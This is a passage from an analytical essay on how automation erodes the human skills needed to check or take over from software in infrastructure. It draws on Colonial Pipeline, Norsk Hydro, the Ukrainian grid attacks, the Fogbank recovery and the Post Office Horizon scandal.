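The model also assumes that the human and the machine make independent errors, that skill fades without practice, and that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. If the same storm that knocks out a control system also damages the power lines, errors will be more frequent during the interruption, and the organisation should keep more skill than it would need if the error rates were equal.

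The assumption that everyone knows when the checker has stopped seems the least safe one for infrastructure. In August 2003, FirstEnergy's operators didn't know that their alarm program had failed. An organisation can't start rebuilding its skills in response to a failure it hasn't noticed, so detection would stay near its lowest level until someone noticed the failure.

### Complacency or incentive?

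The accounting case and the model explain the same behaviour differently, which affects what remedies might work. If managers let skills fade because they don't notice, a yearly test of unaided checking might be enough to change their minds. But if the reason is that practice costs more than it is worth to them, a test would only confirm what they expected, and someone would have to pay for the practice or require it.

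AccComp looks more like complacency, because its team leader said that nobody had recognised the risk while the program was running. But the firm made training compulsory only after the program had gone, which is also what the model predicts. In one version of the model, the first unit of skill is worth 1.98 while the checker is working and 4.38 once it has stopped. A researcher trying to separate the two explanations would have to tell managers, while the software was still running, how much skill their staff had lost, and see whether they restored the practice.

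### Who trains the next experts?

A manager who has decided to keep a skill still needs somebody to learn it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that automation erodes human expertise by depriving future experts of the work they would learn from and by turning current experts' knowledge into training data. The paper presents a theoretical model of an economy moving towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the work people do.

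They call the first problem the "Missing Junior Loop". Junior staff usually learn by doing routine work beside someone more experienced, and routine work is often the easiest to automate. In the model, a group's expertise S changes over time according to

change in S = δ × Eᵞ × (W + σP)¹⁻ᵞ − dS

Here E is time spent in education, W is time spent on real work and P is practice in a simulator. The parameter σ measures how realistic the simulator is, and γ sets how much of the skill comes from theory; both lie between 0 and 1. The parameter δ sets how fast people learn, and d sets how fast they lose expertise.

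The formula multiplies education by practice, so neither can fully replace the other. If they matter equally (γ = 0.5) and a depot cuts its trainees' real work by 90% without giving them a simulator, new learning falls to √0.1, or about 32%, of its former level. If the real work stops, new learning falls to zero, however many courses the trainees attend. That is probably too extreme, since people learn something from courses, but it matches Bainbridge's view that classroom knowledge doesn't last without use.

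Each firm has less incentive to train people in checking than the industry as a whole does, because a depot that trains a young gauger pays for the training and may then lose her to a competitor. If every depot hopes to hire gaugers trained elsewhere, there will soon be none to hire.

Catalini and colleagues call the second problem the "Codifier's Curse". An expert who corrects an AI system's mistakes also produces examples that developers can use to train a better system. The expert earns a good wage for now but helps to make the job unnecessary. Under the track inspection waiver, for instance, a qualified person must decide which of the machine's readings are real defects, and developers could use those decisions to train software to do the reviewing.

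An expert could refuse to label the readings, but other experts usually have the same knowledge, and one of them will take the money. They might all be better off if they all refused, yet each does better by selling first. Taylor put machinists' knowledge into a slide rule in much the same way, except that he had to run his own experiments to get it.

Writing knowledge down can also preserve it. AccComp's accountants recovered partly because the vendor had built so much of their subject into the program, but they lacked access to that knowledge in a form they could use themselves. The curse is most serious for checking if the recorded knowledge exists only inside the system being checked.

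### What the employment figures show

If the junior loop is breaking, employment among young people should be falling in the occupations most exposed to AI, and there is some evidence that it is. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in these occupations. It also cites a report that the largest technology companies hired 25% fewer new graduates in 2024 than in 2023.

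These figures fit the theory but don't prove it. Companies may have hired fewer graduates for other reasons, such as higher interest rates or too much hiring in earlier years. The figures also don't measure how much trainees learn. A company could hire half as many trainees and teach them better, or hire the usual number and only have them watch a screen. And because it takes years to become an expert, even a sharp fall in junior hiring since 2023 would not yet have caused a shortage of senior staff.

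The Codifier's Curse has less support. The 2025 study found stable employment among experienced workers in the same exposed occupations. If experts had already trained their replacements on a large scale, their jobs should have started to disappear. But Catalini and colleagues expect firms to pay experts well for their corrections before replacing them, so stable employment doesn't refute the theory either. A better test would be whether software takes over jobs sooner where employers record experts' corrections than in similar jobs where they don't.

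This is weak evidence about infrastructure, because the occupations most exposed to AI are mainly office jobs, while track inspectors and tank gaugers work outdoors with physical equipment. To judge whether railways and pipelines are training enough people, one would need to know how many apprentices they have and how much checking each apprentice does unaided.

### The case for letting skills go

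People have given up skills for as long as they have had tools, and they were usually right to. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues say that organisations must accept the loss of obsolete skills if they want the benefits of technology. Few drivers of automatic cars need to change gear by hand. Keeping up an old skill also takes time away from learning a new one, and a gauger who learns to calibrate sensors may do more for the depot than one who keeps dipping tanks.

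Staff who lose one skill may also gain another. In their earlier report, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite one study in which users of company-wide planning software didn't lose skills, and another in which employees knew less about the task but made up for it by knowing more about the system. That knowledge helps as long as the system is there, but AccComp's managers took away the program its accountants had learned to use.

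Keeping up a skill can also be dangerous. Track inspectors have to go where trains run for every visual inspection. A gauger has to climb a tank in all weathers and lean over an open hatch. Exposing workers to these risks every day solely to keep them in practice would be hard to justify if they could get the same practice more safely.

AccComp may not have made a mistake. It saved labour for seven years, then had a couple of difficult years but avoided sanctions. The researchers don't say how much money it saved or lost, and the savings may have been larger than the losses.

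Not every organisation needs a human reserve. Gan and Gan point out that the reserve can be small, or even zero, if a second automated check remains available, outside experts can arrive in time, or the organisation can safely stop work until the checker is running again. The depot can close its loading bay for a day, but a grid operator usually can't switch off a city while it investigates an alarm.

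Whether a skill is obsolete depends on what people still need it for. A driver with an automatic gearbox doesn't have to approve each gear change, but AccComp's accountants had to answer for every report. They still needed their skill to check the reports, even though they no longer needed it to produce them. Their managers probably considered only whether the skill was needed for production.

A rough calculation can help a manager decide. Suppose that keeping the depot's gaugers in practice costs $60,000 a year. Every year there is a 1% chance of a serious leak that the software misses, and practised gaugers would prevent half of the damage. If such a leak would cause $5 million of damage, their practice prevents an average loss of

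0.01 × 0.5 × $5,000,000 = $25,000 a year

This is less than the practice costs, so the depot would be right to let the skill lapse, even if it had to pay for all the damage itself. But if the leak would contaminate a town's water and cause $20 million of damage, the practice would save $100,000 a year and be worth keeping.

### When the public is left with the risk

The last calculation counts everyone's losses, but a depot may count only its own. Suppose it would pay for only 30% of the damage, because its insurance and assets are limited and some of the harm is hard to prove in court. The gaugers' practice is then worth $30,000 a year to the depot but still costs $60,000. If the manager ends it, the depot gains $30,000 a year and its neighbours lose protection worth $70,000 a year. Keeping the skill would make financial sense for the depot only if it had to bear at least 60% of the damage.

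Gan and Gan find the same pattern in their model. With a checker of intermediate strength, an organisation that bears all the harm keeps 2.46 units of skill and detects 50% of errors when the checker first stops. One that bears 30% of the harm keeps 0.57 units and detects 23%, and one that bears less than 3.4% never pays for any skill.

Catalini and colleagues describe firms that could check their AI systems but choose not to, because checking would cost more than the firms themselves expect to lose from a failure. Other people bear the rest of the expected loss. The researchers compare the result to a Trojan horse, because the unchecked work looks just like good work until it fails.

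This outcome is more likely in infrastructure for three reasons. A failure, such as a blackout that costs billions of dollars, can do far more damage than the operator could pay for. The people at risk, such as households with wells near a pipeline, usually have no say in how the operator trains its staff and no way to tell that the staff have lost the skill. Cutting practice also saves money in the current year, while the failure may come long after the manager who made the cut has left.

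Making organisations pay for more of the damage should help, but only if the penalty seems real. Cao argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs for invented citations because courts have punished those who didn't. AccComp's accountants stopped checking even though, as Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note, misconduct in tax reporting can bring sanctions for the company and, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant. This is probably because lawyers kept hearing about colleagues who had been caught, while the accountants used their program for seven years without any trouble. Pipeline leaks and blackouts are rare, so an operator's staff may be more like the accountants.

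Full liability also wouldn't guarantee that an organisation is ready for a failure. In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation with the strong checker already bears all of the harm, yet it detects only 21.5% of errors when the checker stops. It keeps little skill because interruptions are uncommon, and on average that saves money. If the public wants it to detect at least half of the errors at any time, someone will have to require it to, which in the model would raise its costs by about 15%. The same requirement would cost nothing for organisations with either of the two weaker checkers, because they would keep enough skill anyway.

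## Can operators take over by hand when the automation stops?

When an organisation's automation stops, it has to rely on whatever skill its people still have. Cyberattacks on Ukrainian electricity companies in 2015, a Norwegian aluminium company in 2019 and an American fuel pipeline in 2021 show how much skill can remain. The attacks tested manual takeover more than auditing, because everyone soon knew that something had stopped. In each case, staff kept part of the system running by hand or restored it by hand. Where they fell short, lack of skill was only one of the reasons.

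### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

Colonial's pipeline runs about 5,500 miles from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor and carries nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of the company's computers. Blount, the chief executive, testified in *Hearing Before the United States Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs* (2021) that a supervisor in the control centre then ordered all operations to stop. Staff began the shutdown at 5:55 and had closed the whole pipeline by 6:10.

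The attackers had locked computers in the office network. A separate network controls the pumps and valves, and a month later investigators still had no evidence that the attack had reached it. But on the morning of 7 May nobody at Colonial could rule that out, and Blount told senators that even a 1% chance justified the shutdown. The pipeline's controls hadn't failed, but the company no longer trusted them and had to search its systems for signs of the attack before it could restart safely.

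While control room staff couldn't see the state of the line, other employees took readings by hand along the whole system and reported them as they went. They also drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the pipeline. The readings were independent evidence of the line's condition, and Colonial could collect them because it still had people who knew where to look.

Colonial also returned a few local lines to manual operation within hours. By the evening of 10 May, according to Colonial Pipeline's *Media Statement Update*, staff were running Line 4, which goes from Greensboro, North Carolina, to Woodbine, Maryland, by hand. They could do so only while there was still fuel in stock to send, because the main lines remained shut.

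Colonial delivered about 967,000 barrels (about 41 million gallons) during the first days of the shutdown, S&P Global (2021) reported on 12 May. The pipeline normally carries more than 100 million gallons a day, so nearly five days of improvised work delivered about 8% of the normal flow.

At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether Colonial could run the pipeline manually in a future attack. Blount said the company would look at that capability, according to the U.S. Senate's transcript, *Senate Hearing 117-429*. He then said that the people who used to run Colonial and other American infrastructure by hand "are retiring or they are gone". He added that Colonial was fortunate to have "that last bit of that generation which allowed us to do what we did".

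Blount gave no figures, so it's impossible to tell how many such people Colonial had left or how many it would have needed. He also didn't say that a shortage of them had kept the main lines shut. His operations team had discussed running the whole system manually and concluded that repairing the damaged office systems would be quicker. Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* (2021) describes this as a decision that paying the ransom and restarting under computer control would be faster, but Blount's answer to Hawley in the U.S. Senate transcript doesn't mention the ransom. His wording is rather muddled, and could even mean that Colonial needed some of the damaged systems for manual operation too.

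The pipeline began returning to full service on the evening of 12 May. Colonial had paid a ransom worth $4.4 million, of which the Justice Department recovered $2.3 million. Nearly 16,000 petrol stations ran out of fuel, according to Hawley, though panic buying emptied many of them.

A year later the pipeline regulator, PHMSA, proposed a civil penalty of $986,400 against Colonial for alleged breaches of its control-room rules, including one on preparing for manual operation. Its inspectors had examined Colonial's procedures in 2020, before the attack. PHMSA alleged that the company had not planned adequately for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand, and that this had worsened the national effects of the outage. Colonial had the right to contest the allegations.

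The U.S. Department of Transportation, PHMSA's parent department, described the manual work more favourably in testimony about the attack. It said that Colonial had moved nearly a million barrels manually within days, with PHMSA's support, and counted this as part of a successful response. The two accounts can both be true, because experienced staff can improvise well on a few lines without a plan, but a company is unlikely to be able to run 5,500 miles of pipeline that way.

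### Norsk Hydro, 2019

On 19 March 2019, ransomware, software that locks computers until the victim pays, hit Norsk Hydro, a company with more than 30,000 employees in 40 countries. The company refused to pay. It cut its network links and shut down its servers, then warned staff not to turn on their computers. Someone wrote the notice for the main entrance by hand because nobody could use a printer.

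Most of the factories could keep going at first because their production equipment wasn't directly connected to the company's shared computer platform. But they soon ran into trouble because they had no access to customer lists or order books, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, which is based on interviews with two Hydro executives. Workers still knew how to make an aluminium tube, but not who had ordered which tubes, and staff searched wastepaper baskets for old printouts.

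A plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium largely escaped this problem because its sales manager distrusted the computer system and printed out all the orders every Monday, putting them in a ring binder. The attack came on a Tuesday. According to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*, his printout became the basis of a complete manual system for the site, and the plant ran more or less as normal.

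Other sites found their own substitutes. In Hamburg, a team relied on a list of 16,000 spare parts that it had printed months earlier. Technical staff in Britain drew plans with pencils and rulers and faxed them. Instead of going back to paper, the IT team in Denmark bought a server and 25 computers, quickly wrote a new, simpler program for the shop floor and installed it at four plants, which got them through the crisis.

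The damage varied widely across the company. Norwegian rules required Hydro to keep the systems at its hydroelectric plants separate from the company's computer platform, and those plants escaped the attack. Extruded Solutions, which pushes aluminium through shaped openings to make parts such as window frames, was hit hardest. It ran at about half capacity in the first days. A week after the attack, most of its units had recovered to 70–80% of normal output, but the one that makes building systems was still producing almost nothing.

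Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communications, told the Norwegian authority that the company had automated certain machines so thoroughly that none of its current workers had ever run them manually. Retired employees came back to offer their knowledge. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) report in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* that staff also pulled old manuals out of filing cabinets and worked by hand for weeks.

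The retirees' return to Hydro is good evidence of a skill gap, since they had experience of the task and current staff had none. The gap probably came more from never learning the task than from forgetting it, because many current workers would have arrived after the machines became automatic. Some newspapers wrote that pensioners had saved Hydro, but Molland wouldn't go that far, and neither account gives the number of retirees who returned or how much they added to output.

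Molland also said that Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" and had learned that it made sense to put some manual controls back. Even retirees who remember how to do the job by hand need those controls to do it.

Most of the company spent six to eight weeks without its usual computers, and full recovery took several months. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority puts the documented losses at more than NOK 800 million, or about $90 million at the exchange rate of the time. Jeffries and colleagues cite a lower estimate of $67–84 million from Hydro's annual report.

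### Ukraine's power grid, 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and disconnected dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The companies stopped relying on remote control and sent crews to switch the substations back on by hand, which restored power within about six hours.

This was possible partly because the equipment could still be operated by hand. A substation connects and disconnects lines with circuit breakers, which are large switches that can interrupt a heavy current. The control room normally operates them remotely, but a worker at the substation can set a breaker to local control and close it there. The attack had opened the breakers without wrecking them, and the lines and transformers were still sound, so the crews didn't have to repair the grid before restoring power.

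The Ukrainian companies also had enough people who could do the switching. Crews have to be close enough to reach the substations quickly, and someone must tell them which breakers to close and in what order, because a worker who connects a line while a colleague is repairing it could kill the colleague. Ukrainian crews were used to switching by hand, whereas Hydro's workers had to operate machines they had never run manually.

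The task was also fairly easy. Closing a breaker is a short procedure with a clear end, and Arthur and colleagues found that people retain such tasks better than open-ended ones. A pipeline, by contrast, needs continuous control. If someone closes a valve while pumps upstream are still running, the pressure can rise dangerously, so people at distant sites have to coordinate for as long as fuel is moving.

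More than two months after the power came back, the control centres were still not fully working because the attackers had damaged the equipment that linked them to the substations. Workers had to keep operating breakers on site. A company that has closed its local depots and cut its crews to save money might manage the first night of such an emergency but not the following two months.

### Skill, data, staff and equipment

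The table compares the three incidents.

| | Colonial Pipeline | Norsk Hydro | Ukrainian grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | The whole pipeline, as a precaution | Office systems, and production at some plants | Supply from dozens of substations |
| What people did by hand | Ran some local lines and Line 4, took readings | Ran machines, rebuilt order records, drew plans | Closed breakers at substations |
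| Who knew how | Older staff, many near retirement | Retirees, for some machines | Working crews |
| How long it took | Five days to begin full restart | Six to eight weeks without normal IT | About six hours to restore supply |
| What it cost | $4.4 million ransom (partly recovered), widespread fuel shortages | More than NOK 800 million | 225,000 customers without power for hours |

The times don't show which of the three had best kept its manual skills, because they measure different things. Ukraine's six hours ended when customers had power again, although the control systems were still damaged. Hydro's six to eight weeks ended when staff got their computers back, and many of its plants were producing metal throughout.

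Slow manual work also doesn't prove that people had lost their skill. Takeover needs skill, but it also needs data, staff and equipment, and whichever is scarcest can limit the result. The fuel depot illustrates this. It ships 6,000 m³ of diesel a week, or 200 tanker loads, which comes to 40 on each of five working days. Suppose its software fails. The staff who know how to load by hand could fill 25 tankers a day. There are enough hand-operated valves for 20. The paper records cover only 10 of the day's orders. Then

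tankers loaded = the smallest of 25, 20 and 10 = 10

Training more people would not raise the depot's output until it had found its orders. A printed order list would double output to 20 tankers a day, but skill would become the limit only after the depot had also fitted more valves. An outsider who didn't know this might blame deskilling for the three-quarters fall in output.

The calculation is a simplification, because one resource can sometimes make up for another. A long-serving worker at the depot may remember what the regular customers order each Tuesday, which would replace some of the missing data. Similarly, the manuals in Hydro's filing cabinets may have made up for some missing experience.

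The Lichtervelde plant is the closest thing to a test of this in the three incidents. The attack hit it on the same day as the company's other plants, but it had its orders on paper and kept running almost normally. This suggests that a lack of data, rather than a lack of skill, held back at least some of the other plants. However, Lichtervelde makes welded tubes, and may be easier to run by hand than a plant with more automated machines. A better comparison would match plants with similar machines and record which had printed orders, manual controls or experienced staff.

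Manual operation requires enough people as well as skilled ones. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a post around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting holidays and sickness. Colonial had about 260 delivery points, and staffing all of them continuously would have taken nearly 1,100 people. The company had about 950 employees, more than 100 of them in IT. In practice it wouldn't have needed someone at every delivery point all the time, but it would also have needed people at pumping stations. Even if every field worker had been an expert in manual operation, Colonial might have struggled to run the whole pipeline that way for long.

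Airports ran into a similar limit in September 2025, when ransomware disabled check-in and boarding software that Collins Aerospace supplies to Heathrow, Brussels, Berlin and other airports. Staff checked in passengers by hand, but Brussels Airport still asked airlines to cancel about half of the departures planned for the following Monday. Writing out a boarding pass takes little skill, but it is much slower than printing one, and an airport with only enough staff and desks for automated check-in can't quickly double them.

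A shortage of skill can also change what managers are willing to try, and so affect the outcome without anyone noticing. Colonial's operations team judged that repairing the computers would be quicker than running the whole pipeline by hand. With more experienced people or a rehearsed plan, the team might have judged differently. Blount's testimony gives the team's conclusion but not its estimates of how long manual operation would take to set up or how many people it would need, so it doesn't settle the question. An operator could write down both estimates before an emergency, then test them on one section of the line while the people who remember how to run it are still at work.

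## What happens when the people who could check the system have retired?

At Norsk Hydro and Colonial, many of the people who remembered the manual work had retired or were close to it, but at least everyone knew something had stopped. Suppose instead that the depot's software keeps running after both gaugers have left. The stock report appears every morning and the tankers load on time, but nobody on staff can tell whether the figures are right.

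### The depot without its gaugers

Errors will gradually accumulate at the depot. Contractors replace gauges, tank floors sink and programmers update the software, and each change can introduce a mistake that leaves no residual. Suppose this happens once every five years on average. After ten years without independent checks, the depot will have about two such errors. Yearly checks that caught 80% of the errors present would have kept the average number at or below 0.25.

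Errors can also cancel out, which hides them. Say the pipeline meter reads 0.5% too high, which adds 25 m³ to a typical week's receipts. Years ago, someone made the books balance by setting the loading meters to read 25 m³ a week too high as well, so customers have been paying for fuel they never received. When a technician fits an accurate pipeline meter, the books show an unexplained gain of 25 m³ a week. Staff who don't know about the old adjustment will probably blame the new meter rather than the loading meters.

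Some errors grow the longer a system runs. In February 1991 an American Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reports that investigators pointed to an error of 0.0001% in how the software represented time. After 100 hours of continuous operation, an error of that size amounts to about a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre. Engineers had already found the fault, but the corrected software arrived a day too late. If nobody had been able to find the fault, the army would have had no correction to send.

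Alarms also become hard to interpret. When the residual reached 60 m³, the old gaugers might have remembered that the gauge on Tank 6 sticks in frost and checked it first. Their successors have only an instruction to investigate any residual above 51 m³. If ten alarms sound in a year and only one is real, they can stop loading all ten times, or start dismissing alarms and risk dismissing the real one, as people did at THORP.

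The manager will probably call the software's supplier. The supplier may be honest and competent, but it will examine the problem with its own tools and assumptions, and the depot can't judge the answer. The US Air Force got into a similar position when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, was refurbishing the B61 nuclear bomb. An Air Force project officer was supposed to review the design and tests. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, Air Force officials said that this officer lacked the technical and managerial expertise for the job. The Air Force didn't object to missing tests until NNSA had finished most of its testing and was preparing for full production. NNSA agreed to do more tests, but planned to complete them only after the refurbished bombs had gone back into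 the stockpile.

### Why a replacement is hard to test

If the depot decides to buy new software, the usual way to test it is to run it alongside the old system and compare their outputs. This works if somebody can find out which system is right when the outputs differ. If nobody can, the depot ends up treating the old system's output as correct.

Suppose the old software has classified 10,000 tank readings as sound or faulty, 200 of them wrongly. The depot tries two replacements on the same readings. One reproduces all the old software's judgements, including the errors. The other avoids all the old errors but makes 100 new ones.

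| Replacement | Agrees with the old software | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy | 10,000 | 9,800 |
| Better software | 9,700 | 9,900 |

The better software makes half as many mistakes, but it fails 300 comparisons that the copy passes, so a manager who saw only the middle column would buy the copy.

If a worker had dipped the tank each time the two systems disagreed, the depot would have found that the better software was right in 200 of the 300 cases. The worker would also have had to dip some tanks where the systems agreed, because both can make the same error. Both checks require someone who can measure a tank properly, and the depot no longer employs anyone who can.

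An old specification can cause the same trouble as an old system. NNSA tested the B61 against requirements from the 1960s, including conditions that the military no longer used. The military should have reviewed the critical requirement in 2001 and 2002. GAO found that it took two more years to tell NNSA that the requirement was unnecessary, and another two to change it. Meanwhile, NNSA spent time and money developing a substitute material to meet the requirement.

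### Why a manual doesn't replace the people

The depot could have asked its gaugers to write down everything they knew before they left. They would have recorded a good deal, but probably not all of it. Sociologists call the missing part tacit knowledge, which Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi define as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*).

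That definition covers two problems. A gauger could easily write down that the gauge on Tank 6 sticks in frost, but nobody has asked him and he has never thought it worth recording. An interviewer might learn this from him in an afternoon. He may also be able to see when the fuel has settled enough to measure, without being able to say exactly what he sees. A trainee would have to stand beside him after several deliveries to learn to see it too.

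*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) applies this idea to the atomic bomb. It argues that nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be "uninvented" if design work stopped and the designers had no successors to teach. The physics would still be in textbooks, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to solve many practical problems again.

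MacKenzie and Spinardi's historical evidence, summarised in their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), comes from attempts to copy the first American design. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Even with Stalin's full support, Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb, and ended up with a noticeably different design.

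The four years the Soviet Union took don't measure how long it needed to recreate the missing know-how, because it also had to produce plutonium after a devastating war. Britain had fewer gaps in its knowledge and still struggled, but it also had to build an industry. The cases show that a detailed description was not enough, but not how much of the delay came from a lack of tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people prepared to take short cuts could put together a crude device fairly quickly.

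Laboratory science provides a simpler example than bomb production. Physicists in Russia measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western scientists first managed to repeat the measurement in 1999, about twenty years later. He attributes at least some of the delay to their lack of tacit knowledge of the method.

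Tacit knowledge matters for checking as well as making. American nuclear weapons designers use computer programs, which ran to as many as a million lines in the 1990s, but the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that the programs did not remove the need for human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers were left in the country at the time, and they were retiring fast. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes interviews in which senior laboratory managers also said that confidence in the stockpile ultimately rests on expert judgement.

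The laboratories no longer carry out nuclear test explosions, which makes it harder to train that judgement. Gusterson (2005) describes them trying to teach a new generation to maintain devices it cannot test, and reports that even a change of epoxy can alarm the design team. A trainee gauger can compare her reading with a second measurement of the same tank, but a trainee weapons designer can compare her prediction only with a simulation or an old test record. If her teachers share a mistaken belief, she may learn it and have no way to discover the mistake.

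### Fogbank

The best-documented attempt to recover lost industrial knowledge also comes from the American nuclear stockpile. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank until 1989. The government later dismantled the production facility and kept only a pilot plant that could make small test quantities.

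In 2000 NNSA began a programme to extend the life of the W76 warhead, and needed more Fogbank. It recognised at the start that making the material was one of the programme's highest risks. GAO found that NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left.

NNSA planned to relearn the process by experimenting in the pilot plant while contractors built a new factory, then allowing two years of trial production. It also planned to look into an alternative material. The plan was sensible, but the agency carried out little of it on time. It stopped funding the pilot plant after 2003 to pay for other programmes, and resumed the work in 2004. The factory opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules. NNSA had dropped the alternative material early on because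 it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. An internal review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that such reasoning was often wrong.

In March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue" but missed its September deadline. It produced the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

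GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of that, less than a third, on solving the Fogbank production problems and $23 million on developing the alternative material after all. The other $24 million kept the Pantex assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included keeping up the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble.

The batches were bad because the new Fogbank was too pure. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret* recounts the explanation that Los Alamos National Laboratory published in 2009. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new factory removed an impurity that the warhead design needed. The old process had left enough of it in by chance. The original makers had not known it was needed, so they had never measured or controlled it. The new team had to work out how much was needed and change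 the process to include it.

Interviewing every retired worker might therefore not have revealed the problem. One of them could have described the old cleaning step, and a clever listener might have noticed that the new one differed, but nobody could have explained why the difference mattered. As long as the old plant ran the same way, it preserved a property its staff knew nothing about, and replacing it with a better plant removed that protection.

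The old Fogbank was the standard, even with its impurities, because the warheads that had performed in past nuclear tests contained it. Anyone who judged the new Fogbank by purity would have thought it was an improvement. The Navy preferred Fogbank to any alternative because it had been used in those tests. In 2000 the laboratory's computer models could not show conclusively that a substitute would behave the same way, and NNSA could not check by exploding a warhead that contained one.

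NNSA disputed GAO's account in a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency denied losing the recipe for Fogbank or the knowledge of how to make it. It said it had faced the ordinary difficulties of building a complex production line from scratch, which retirements had made worse, and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original. The Center criticised a newspaper for treating the delay as proof of vanishing expertise, and said GAO's report showed terrible management instead.

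Management deserves much of the blame. GAO noted that the factory's late start matched the programme's delay almost exactly. But NNSA needed two years of trial production only because it had to relearn the process, and bad management then used up half of that time. NNSA may also be right that it still had a recipe, but that recipe did not include the impurity.

### Skilled people whom nobody believed: Horizon

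An organisation can end up in the same position while its skilled people are still at work if it refuses to act on what they find. The British Post Office did this for more than a decade. Around 2000 it equipped thousands of branches with Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and ran. Most branches belonged to subpostmasters, self-employed people who typically ran a shop with a post office counter.

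Subpostmasters regularly counted the cash and stock in the branch, and Horizon compared their count with the amount expected from its records. The depot's stock report works in much the same way, except that a person dips a tank instead of counting banknotes. When a subpostmaster's count was lower than Horizon's figure, the Post Office usually treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt, and sometimes as theft.

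The Dalmellington bug, which came to light in 2015 and was named after the Scottish branch where it appeared, shows how Horizon could record a debt even when the cash had been counted correctly. A subpostmaster was transferring £8,000 in cash to a smaller outreach branch when the screen seemed to freeze. She pressed the button several times, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. According to the system, the outreach branch had received £32,000, so it appeared to be £24,000 short, although anyone could check the actual amount by counting the banknotes.

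But counting the cash doesn't show how much there should be. If the cash is £24,000 short of the expected total, someone may have stolen money or the expected total may be wrong. To find out, an investigator has to go through the transactions. In 2004 Lee Castleton, the subpostmaster at Bridlington in Yorkshire, called the helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer for the trial, and he lost. The court also ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs, and he went bankrupt.

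Subpostmasters lacked most of what an auditor needs apart from skill:

- **Records.** Their terminals gave them limited reports. Fujitsu held the full audit data and a log of known errors, which branches couldn't consult.
- **Access.** They couldn't examine the software or see what Fujitsu's engineers were doing. Those engineers could change branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office denied for years.
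- **Authority.** Horizon had no function for disputing a shortfall. To open the next accounting period, a subpostmaster had to pay the money or accept the figure and take it up with the Post Office afterwards. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

In December 2019 the High Court ruled against the Post Office in *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)*, a case brought by hundreds of subpostmasters. Mr Justice Fraser compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to "maintaining that the earth is flat". He found that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust, that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts.

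A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, then examined how this had gone on for so long. The first volume of its report (2025) deals mainly with the harm to victims and their compensation. It estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and finds that the scandal may have led at least 13 people to take their own lives. It also finds that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the early system could make errors, but the organisation still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

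More training for subpostmasters would not have solved this, because many of them detected the error on the day it occurred. A company that plans to keep a few experts in case its software fails should therefore ask who will have to listen to them and what records they can demand. The depot could easily repeat the mistake by telling its last gauger to change his dip reading to match the screen.

### The technicians who certify air traffic control

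American air traffic control still has people who can check its equipment and who, unlike subpostmasters, have the authority to act on what they find. Technicians at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) maintain the radars, radios and landing aids that controllers and pilots use. They also certify the equipment by measuring its performance against set limits and deciding whether it is fit for use. A technician who isn't satisfied can withdraw the certification.

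Keeping enough people who understand the older systems is difficult. In January 2023 the system that sends safety notices to pilots failed, and the FAA briefly stopped departures nationwide. The agency then reviewed its 138 air traffic control systems and rated 51 unsustainable and 54 potentially unsustainable, according to *Air Traffic Control* (2024), a report by the congressional auditors who investigated Fogbank. The auditors reported that the ageing systems were hard to maintain because spare parts were unavailable and technicians with the right expertise had retired.

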